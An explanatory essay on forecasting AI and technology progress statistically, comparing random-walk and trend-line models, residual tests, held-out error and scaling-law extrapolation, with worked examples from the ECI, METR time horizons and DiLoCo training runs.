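They chose the random walk over the trend line mainly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially for the near future. An earlier study that fitted trend lines to similar data had less accurate short-term forecasts and relied on ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons. The random walk gives a formula for how forecast errors should grow with the horizon, so one test can combine errors for transistors and beer once each error is divided by its technology's volatility.

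Farmer and Lafond's test was a hindcast. For each technology, they picked a past year, estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast every later year in the data. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m, as predicted, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each shock carry over into the next year:

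y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

Each year's change then has a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²) with the next year's. If θ is positive, a year of above-average progress tends to be followed by another, and the variance of a long-range forecast rises by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25, while choosing the value that best matched the forecast errors gave 0.63. A θ of 0.63 means that neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.45 and that the forecast variance is 1.9 times what it would be if changes were uncorrelated. Because the forecasts overlap, they tested both values on simulated datasets with the same structure. The distribution of errors was compatible with 0.63 (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21) but not with 0.25 (p-values of 0.001 to 0.011), and even less with zero.

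The agreement at 0.63 is less impressive than it sounds, since they chose that value to match the errors. Still, the same value worked for horizons from one to 20 years, which is some evidence for the model. They doubt that all technologies share one θ, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests the model is missing something. They also kept only the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the full period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. This probably makes past trends look more reliable than they were.

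Their forecast for solar panels depends on the correlation. Costs had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. With θ at 0.63, the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 was about 5%, compared with about 1% if the same formula assumes independent shocks.

### Does it help to know production?

One objection to forecasting from time is that time does not cause progress. Many analysts instead use an experience curve, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches on 51 of the technologies. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the random walk in time, even though it had the advantage of using known future production. When one method made a large error, the other usually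 did too.

Production tended to grow exponentially. Cumulative production adds up all past years, which smooths out fluctuations, so its logarithm rises almost in a straight line. A regression on that logarithm is therefore nearly the same as a regression on time. Cumulative production would help forecasts most if its growth varied a lot, because its effect would then be easier to estimate.

Lafond and colleagues found little reason in the residuals to trust a regression of cost levels on production levels. The Durbin-Watson statistic was below R² in about half of the cases, and unit-root tests on the residuals generally did not find cointegration. They call these checks suggestive because the tests are unreliable in small samples. They modeled yearly changes instead of levels, but acknowledge that differencing does not solve the problem well here because growth in experience varied so little.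 Their results therefore don't rule out that the experience curve is spurious.

### What carries over to AI?

Neither study includes AI systems. The variance formula is algebra, so it applies to any series with independent, lasting shocks, but the value of θ depends on the data. Much of the cost data consists of yearly averages, and averaging a random walk creates positive correlation between its changes. An ECI score belongs to a single model and contains measurement error, which lowers the correlation because a score that is too high by chance makes the next change smaller. The correlations of −0.21 and 0.11 between ECI changes don't support a value as high as 0.45, though they are very imprecise.

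The comparison with experience curves probably applies to AI. Training compute has grown steadily, much as cumulative production did, so while that growth continues, a forecast based on compute should be about as accurate as one based on the date. If compute growth slowed, only the compute-based forecast would change, and it would be right only if compute causes the gains.

Farmer and Lafond pooled forecast errors from dozens of technologies. This is harder to do for AI because the ECI and METR's time horizon measure many of the same models over the same few years.

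They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, which suggests that lasting shocks to AI progress could be large. The standard deviation of the shocks was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. METR's time horizons have grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2019, or 1.28 in logarithms, which would imply yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 1, or a factor of 2.7. This extrapolates beyond the data, because the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year.

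Shocks of that size are compatible with the R² of at least 0.96 for METR's trend line, because the line is fitted to whatever path the walk happened to take. Over six years, such a walk would typically stay within a factor of about 1.9 of its own fitted line, and METR's typical residual was a factor of 1.6. A close fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence that future horizons will stay near the line.

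### Forecasting the ECI for September 2026

The ECI provides a small test. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.3 on 23 April 2026. The next table shows forecasts of the record on 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, based only on the record-setters up to 23 April. In the random walk, the variance of each shock is proportional to the time between releases.

| Model | Forecast | 95% interval | Interval three years ahead | Forecast with re-estimated scores |
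|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, all 17 models | 163.8 | 156.3 to 171.4 | ±10.7 | 164.0 |
| Line, without GPT-4 | 166.4 | 162.7 to 170.2 | ±5.7 | 166.7 |
| Random walk, all 17 models | 165.5 | 159.0 to 171.9 | ±24.6 | 165.9 |
| Random walk, without GPT-4 | 167.1 | 162.0 to 172.3 | ±21.3 | 167.7 |

Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Every interval contains that score, so it doesn't rule out any of the four models. With or without GPT-4, the random walk's forecast was closer than the line's, largely because the random walk started from GPT-5.5 Pro's score, which was above both lines.

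The line fitted without GPT-4 had failed the Durbin-Watson test but missed by 0.6 points, while the line with GPT-4, for which the test was inconclusive, missed by 3.2. The line without GPT-4 was closer because its steeper slope happened to match progress over the next few months. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, whose residuals had passed the test, predicted 165.3 and missed by 1.7, even though its data included a later model.

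The differences between the best forecasts are too small to mean much, because Epoch AI's refits of the index shift the scores by similar amounts. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 160 when the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken it, and 161.7 in the 1 September edition. The last column of the table repeats the forecasts with that edition's scores. The random walk without GPT-4 had been closest, missing by 0.1 points, but with the newer scores it misses by 0.7 and the line without GPT-4 misses by only 0.3.

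The choice of date matters even more. Every data point is a day on which a model set a record, and so is 3 September. In the edition of 1 September, the highest score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. Judged against that score on 31 August, all four forecasts would have been too high. The line with GPT-4, which was the worst forecast for 3 September, would have been the best, missing by 1.4 points, while the others would have missed by 3.3 to 5.1.

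## Should a forecast depend on residual tests?

One policy is to extrapolate only from a curve that passes a residual test. An extrapolation depends heavily on the formula, and a formula that misses a pattern in the data is unlikely to do better beyond them. If a curve fails, the test has also rejected assumptions that the usual prediction interval relies on. And fixing the rule in advance stops forecasters from keeping whichever curve gives the date they expected. But the tests have so little power with 10 to 30 AI models that a pass means little, and sometimes no available curve passes, though the forecaster still has to forecast something.

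Another policy is to ignore residual tests and judge each model by its held-out error. Every simple formula for AI progress is wrong in some way, so forecasters don't need to test whether one is exactly right. Held-out error measures prediction directly and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But a model that predicts the next training run well may still be badly wrong about a run a thousand times larger.

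The remaining policy is to use residual tests to choose the prediction interval and the alternative models, but not to reject a forecast. A curve in the residuals calls for a different correction from serial correlation, and a pass/fail rule doesn't distinguish between them. The danger is that a forecaster who may add alternative models at will can make the range so wide that no outcome would count against the forecast.

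### When a wrong model forecasts well

The case against a pass/fail rule comes mainly from economics. In *Forecasting economic processes*, Clements and Hendry (1998) argued for a theory of forecasting that allows for both wrong models and structural breaks. They warned that when a model's parameters change, its fit to past data may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts. According to the theory, forecast failure, meaning forecasts much worse than the past fit would suggest, comes mostly from location shifts, and a wrong model by itself does surprisingly little harm.

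To see why, suppose that a laboratory retrains a model of the same size every month on fresh text. Its loss in a given month is

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

where θ is the average loss, z is the quality of that month's text, κ is the average quality and ε is noise. A forecaster who has never heard of text quality predicts θ every month. Her error is β(z − κ) + ε, which averages zero because z keeps returning to κ. If text quality moves the loss by 0.03 in a typical month and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, her errors have a standard deviation of about 0.032. That is three times what a fully informed forecaster would achieve. But her past residuals had the same spread, so an interval based on them is about the right width. The omitted variable has cost her accuracy without biasing her forecasts.

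Suppose the laboratory then switches to a harder validation text and the average loss rises by 0.1. This location shift makes every forecast 0.1 too low, including those of a rival who knew θ, β and κ exactly and measured text quality each month. Both forecasters stay wrong until they re-estimate θ. A change in β would do less damage, because if text quality started to matter more while θ stayed the same, the uninformed forecaster's errors would grow but still average zero.

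A residual test could therefore reject a harmless model and pass one that is about to fail. If text quality drifts slowly from month to month, the uninformed forecaster's residuals are serially correlated, and a Durbin-Watson test may well reject her model even though her forecasts are unbiased. The rival's model could pass because its residuals show no problem until the day of the shift.

Serial correlation matters when judging the forecasts afterwards, because it can make standard errors too small, and ordinary forecast errors can then look like evidence that the model has broken down.

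### Why a trend is a different case

The argument depends on the omitted variable having a constant mean, and most of what a trend in AI progress leaves out has no constant mean. Suppose that the true curve is a + bt + ct², where t is the date, and an analyst fits a straight line. The omitted variable is t², which never returns to an average. If the data are spread evenly from −h to h, the line absorbs the average of the squared term, h²/3, and the remaining misfit at date t is

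c(t² − h²/3)

At either end of the data, the misfit is (2/3)ch². With seven evenly spaced points, it is about 2.2 times as large at the next point. It is 13 times as large when the forecast extends past the data by the full length of the data range, and 37 times as large at twice that distance. A misfit barely visible in the residuals can therefore dominate the error in a distant forecast.

The kinds of error grow at different rates.

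| What the fitted line misses | Systematic error k steps beyond the data |
|---|---|
| A variable with a constant mean | 0 |
| A jump of size δ at the end of the data | δ |
| A change of γ per step in the growth rate | γk |
| Curvature, ct² | roughly ck² when k is large |

Only the first row describes the harmless case. Under the theory, a wrong model is therefore acceptable if it omits a variable such as the random seed or a passing fluctuation in data quality, but not if it omits an irreducible loss, whose effect grows with every order of magnitude. In that case, a test for curvature, such as RESET, checks for the kind of mistake that matters most far from the data.

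### A slowdown that past residuals cannot show

The theory also says that a location shift can make even a correct model's forecasts fail, and this half applies to AI without any such qualification. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a possible example in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observe that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and development both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, and ask what would happen to the time horizon if compute growth slowed.

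In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the algorithms improve. In the long run, each 1% of growth in experimental compute then produces a fixed percentage of growth in efficiency. If training and experimental compute grow together, this gives

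growth of the time horizon = s · (1 + r) · growth of compute

where s is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r. The product s(1 + r) is then about 0.9, so time horizons should grow almost as fast as compute. Halving compute growth would halve the growth of the time horizon.

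The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under these projections, compute grows at nearly its past pace until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Delays are longer for later milestones because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

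No test on the data up to 2025 could distinguish these two futures, because they share every observation and therefore every residual and test statistic. The evidence that would distinguish them is outside the series, in spending plans, chip production and electricity supply.

Residuals still matter to this forecast, but in a different regression. To check that s is constant, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 30 pairs of compute and time horizon, with most of the time horizons imputed from benchmark scores. After the team adjusted compute for how efficiently each model split it between size and data, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 94.9% of the variation within the groups, but the data flattened somewhat at the top. A curved formula explained 97.2%, removing almost half of the variation the line left unexplained.

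With the curve instead of the line, the slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by seven years rather than two. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are weak evidence for either shape. The result still shows that a residual test is worth running on the relationship the forecast uses to predict the slowdown's effect.

The forecast also has weaknesses that no test on those two families would find. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. That would be a location shift in the opposite direction, and past residuals would not reveal it either. The assumption of steady growth up to 2025 is also doubtful, since METR's doubling times are shorter for recent models. If compute growth did not speed up to match, the two growth rates were not proportional even in the past.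 The faster recent trend also makes the paper's calendar dates probably too late, although its comparison between the two compute paths is still informative.

### Does choosing models by tests improve forecasts?

Simulations can test this more cleanly than real data because the researcher knows the true model. Clements and Hendry (2002), in *Modelling methodology and forecast failure*, generated data from either a small model or a larger one that contains it, then compared forecasts from always using the small model, always using the large one, and using tests to select variables. One strategy, general-to-specific, starts with a large model and removes variables that the tests do not support.

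They found little evidence that such selection leads to serious overfitting, or that it makes forecasts fail much more often than they should. The effects of selection were fairly small overall. Using the right model mattered more when the parameters changed over time. Testing first therefore seems to do little harm, and the results suggest it has modest benefits under stable conditions, as the theory predicts.

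Economists often set aside part of the data, see which of two models predicts it better, and then apply a Diebold-Mariano test. The test's null hypothesis is that the two models have equal expected losses from forecast errors, for example equal mean squared errors. Many researchers keep the simpler model unless the other one is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, simulated how adding the test to the comparison affects the next forecast.

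In each of 1,000 artificial series per setting, they compared two models over roughly the second half of the data and used the winner to predict the last observation. They chose the winner once by lower error alone and once by also requiring significance at the 5% level. The table summarises the results for series of 100 and 200 observations.

| Simulated data | Effect of adding the test, 100 observations | 200 observations |
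|---|---|---|
| The simpler model is a special case of the richer one, which is correct | Larger errors in almost every setting, except where the simpler model is also correct | Mostly larger errors, but by less |
| Usually both models are too simple, and neither contains the other | Smaller errors in 34 of 48 settings, larger in 10 | Smaller in 25, larger in 12 |
| Output growth that behaves differently in recessions | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
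| A model of British inflation | Mean squared error rises from 0.178 to 0.187 | Rises from 0.180 to 0.182 |

The test biases the choice towards the simpler model. This improves forecasts when the simpler model tends to forecast better anyway, as it usually did in the second row, and worsens them otherwise. In the first design, the procedure with the test still chose the simpler model in 20% of the series where that model was most clearly wrong.

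Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, explain why the extra test is so conservative. If the held-out part is a fixed share of a long series, choosing the model with the lower held-out error is roughly equivalent to using the AIC. For one extra parameter, the AIC already works like a significance test at a level of almost 16%, so a further test at 5% makes an existing requirement stricter.

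They also show that in series of 50 or 100 observations, a model with one parameter too few often predicted better than the correct model, which had to estimate an extra coefficient from little data. The advantage shrank in longer series. This supports judging models by held-out error, and it is a good reason not to discard every model that a sensitive test rejects.

Neither paper tests residual diagnostics. The Diebold-Mariano test compares the forecast errors of two models, while a Durbin-Watson or RESET test looks for a pattern in the residuals of one. But the default has a similar effect in both cases. A forecaster using RESET keeps the fitted formula unless the evidence against it is strong, so with a dozen models this test will also often favour the simpler formula. That may be a sensible default for forecasts one step ahead, where an extra parameter adds more error than it removes.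 For a distant forecast, wrongly keeping a straight line can cause a much larger error than wrongly adding a curve, and a 5% threshold does not reflect this difference.

The specific numbers do not apply to AI forecasts, because the simulated series were several times longer than any AI trend and the forecasts were only one or two steps ahead.

### Holding out the largest runs

Scaling laws offer a better test of extrapolation, because a laboratory can fit the small models and then train a large one. Choshen and colleagues ran this test on published models by holding out the largest size in each family. Their scaling laws typically reached a best error of about 4%, compared with an average error of 18% from assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one.

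However, an error of 4% is too coarse for many comparisons in this debate, since rival formulas often differ by 1% or less within the range of the data. The measure also ignores the sign of the error. A scaling law that is always 3% too optimistic at the largest size gets the same score as one that is 3% too high half the time and 3% too low the other half. Only the consistent optimism suggests that the curve is bending away from the formula, so the sign is worth reporting too.

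In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary data-parallel training, where machines synchronise at every step, with DiLoCo, which trains several copies of a model separately and synchronises them only occasionally. For each method, they tuned models at seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted a power law without an irreducible loss term. They then trained larger models, with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and concluded that the power laws predicted their losses to within a few percent.

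A power law fitted to the published losses of the seven smaller models under ordinary training has an R² of 0.999. But its residuals are positive for the two smallest models, negative for the next three and positive for the two largest. Omitting an irreducible loss term produces this pattern. Of three residual tests applied to the fit, only RESET rejects the power law, with an F of about 59 against a threshold of 7.7. The runs test does not reject it (p = 0.20), and the Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.95 is inconclusive.

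The next table compares that power law with three alternatives, all using only the seven smaller models. The percentages are errors relative to the actual loss.

| Forecast | 4 billion parameters (actual loss 2.224) | 10 billion parameters (actual loss 2.090) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.205 (−0.8%) | 2.021 (−3.3%) |
| Power law, raised by its residual for the largest model | 2.215 (−0.4%) | 2.030 (−2.9%) |
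| Power law fitted to the three largest models only | 2.223 (0.0%) | 2.049 (−2.0%) |
| Power law plus an irreducible loss | 2.229 (+0.2%) | 2.069 (−1.0%) |

The rejected formula did worst at both sizes, and its 95% prediction interval for the largest model, 1.99 to 2.06, did not include the actual result. An error of 3.3% is respectable compared with the 4% that Choshen and colleagues found, but it is large in terms of compute. The power law predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters would reach the loss that actually took 10 billion, and at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the smaller model needs only half as much compute.

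Held-out error would also have shown the power law's misfit. When both formulas are fitted without the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the power law predicts that model's loss with an error of 0.9%, compared with about 0.3% for the formula with an irreducible loss. The residual test and held-out error agree here because a smooth misfit that leaves a curve in the residuals also makes the next prediction less accurate.

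Some of the remaining gap at 10 billion parameters may be due to tuning. The team predicted the learning rate and batch size for the two largest models instead of searching for the best values. For one version of DiLoCo, two ways of predicting those settings gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086 at 10 billion parameters, a difference of 0.8%, which is almost as large as the remaining error of the formula with an irreducible loss.

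Held-out data become a weaker test once researchers use them to choose a fit. Charles and colleagues compared four formulas for how DiLoCo's loss depends on model size and the number of copies. They fitted each formula from 256 starting points, then used the held-out losses at 2.4 billion parameters to choose both the coefficients and the formula. The chosen formula had an average error of 0.25%, compared with 0.44% for a simple power law in both variables. But the same power law had an average error of about 1.2% on the same models when the team fitted it by ordinary regression, without using the held-out losses. At least part of the drop from 1.2% to 0.44% probably comes from choosing coefficients that happened to suit those models. A fair comparison of the four formulas would need another set of runs.

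For trends over time, there is much less held-out data. The latest few models are the natural choice to hold out, but they share developers and methods and cover only a few months. Error on those models can be used to rank forecasts for the next release, but it is little evidence about forecasts for the end of the decade. Several trend shapes already fit METR's data about equally well.

### Matching the response to the finding

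A failed test is most useful when it leads to a specific change in the forecast. The main options are below.

| Finding | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Fit rival formulas and report each forecast | Extra parameters make each forecast noisier |
| Serial correlation | Robust or clustered standard errors, or a block bootstrap | Unreliable with few models or few developers |
| Serial correlation that may reflect lasting shocks | Difference the series | Much wider long-range intervals |
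| Unequal variance | Weight the precise observations more | The weights are themselves uncertain |
| Recent residuals all of one sign | Intercept correction | Adds the noise in the latest observations |

*Curvature.* The rival formulas should include some with a reason behind them, such as an irreducible loss or an interaction between model size and data. The repaired scaling laws described earlier came from this kind of work, and they predicted moderately larger runs better. But if the noise stays the same, adding a squared term to the power law above raises the standard error of the prediction by 29% at 4 billion parameters and by 85% at 10 billion. In that ladder the squared term was still worth adding because it cut the estimated noise by about 70%, though it might not be with noisier data.

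Three methods can account for serial correlation in the residuals. Robust standard errors estimate the correlation between neighbouring residuals and adjust for it. Clustered standard errors allow any correlation among the errors of models from the same developer. A block bootstrap resamples runs of consecutive residuals, so the simulated series keep some of the original correlation. All three leave the fitted line unchanged and usually widen the uncertainty around its slope.

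These corrections also need more data than AI trends usually provide. The 17 record-setters in the ECI series come from only three developers, which is too few groups for reliable clustering. A block bootstrap on the 16 models after GPT-4 has only 13 blocks of four to draw from. The corrected standard error is probably better than the textbook one, but it can still be too small.

Differencing goes further and turns the trend line into a random walk with drift. This protects the forecast against a past jump in level, but if the errors were temporary, it discards useful information. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of either. In the ECI forecasts without GPT-4, the random walk's interval three years ahead was almost four times as wide as the trend line's.

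When the error variance differs between observations, weighted least squares gives each observation a weight inversely proportional to its variance. This makes the estimates more precise if the variances are known, but they seldom are. Mistakes in the variances can make the estimates much worse because the weights vary so much. Under the rule of thumb from Porian and colleagues, the weights could differ by a factor of 625, and the fit would then depend almost entirely on the lowest losses.

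That can be an advantage when the formula is slightly wrong, because the largest models are closest to the forecast. In the table above, the power law fitted to only the three largest models beat the one fitted to all seven. But three points leave one degree of freedom, and the 95% interval at 10 billion parameters widens to about 3% on each side. Weighting alone doesn't correct the interval either, which should use the variance expected at the next run's size.

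When recent residuals all have the same sign, a forecaster can use intercept correction, which adds the latest residual, or the average of the last few, to the forecast. If the last m observations have all shifted by δ and the noise has variance σ², the correction changes the expected squared error from σ² + δ² to σ²(1 + 1/m), ignoring uncertainty in the fitted curve. It therefore reduces this error if the shift is larger than σ/√m, which is one standard deviation of the noise for a single residual and half a standard deviation for four.

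If there was no shift, the correction only adds noise. The standard deviation of the forecast error rises by 41% when the correction uses one residual and by 12% when it uses four. Averaging more residuals adds less noise, but the correction then responds more slowly to a real shift. If the errors fade over time, the correction should fade at the same rate, so it matters mostly for the next few steps.

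### Near and distant forecasts

To forecast one step beyond the data, a forecaster mostly needs the right starting point. In the scaling ladder above, intercept correction halved the power law's error at 4 billion parameters, which is 1.7 times the size of the largest fitted model. A test for serial correlation helps at this range because it indicates whether the latest residual will persist. Held-out error is a good measure of these forecasts, since another run or release soon provides a comparable observation. A forecaster with a good record at this distance can reasonably tolerate a failed residual test.

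At 10 billion parameters, the same correction removed only about an eighth of the error, while changing the formula removed more than two thirds. The formula matters even more at a trillion parameters, where the power law predicts a loss of 1.30 and the version with an irreducible loss predicts 1.52. A new random seed or a better estimate of the noise would hardly change that gap.

If RESET rejects a curve, a forecaster should at least not present that curve and its interval alone in a distant forecast. The forecaster can report the rival curves side by side or combine them with stated weights. Weights based on past fit are not very reliable when the rivals fit almost equally well, and an average date can hide the fact that one of the curves never reaches the milestone.

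Passing a residual test doesn't justify a narrow interval for a long-range forecast. A bend too small to detect in a dozen observations can still grow into the largest error in the forecast, and compute growth may change for reasons that don't show up in the data. Forecasters can address this second problem by stating the compute growth they assume and repeating the forecast with slower growth, as Whitfill and colleagues did. Costantini and Kunst's extra significance test wouldn't help with this, because it also compares models only on existing observations.
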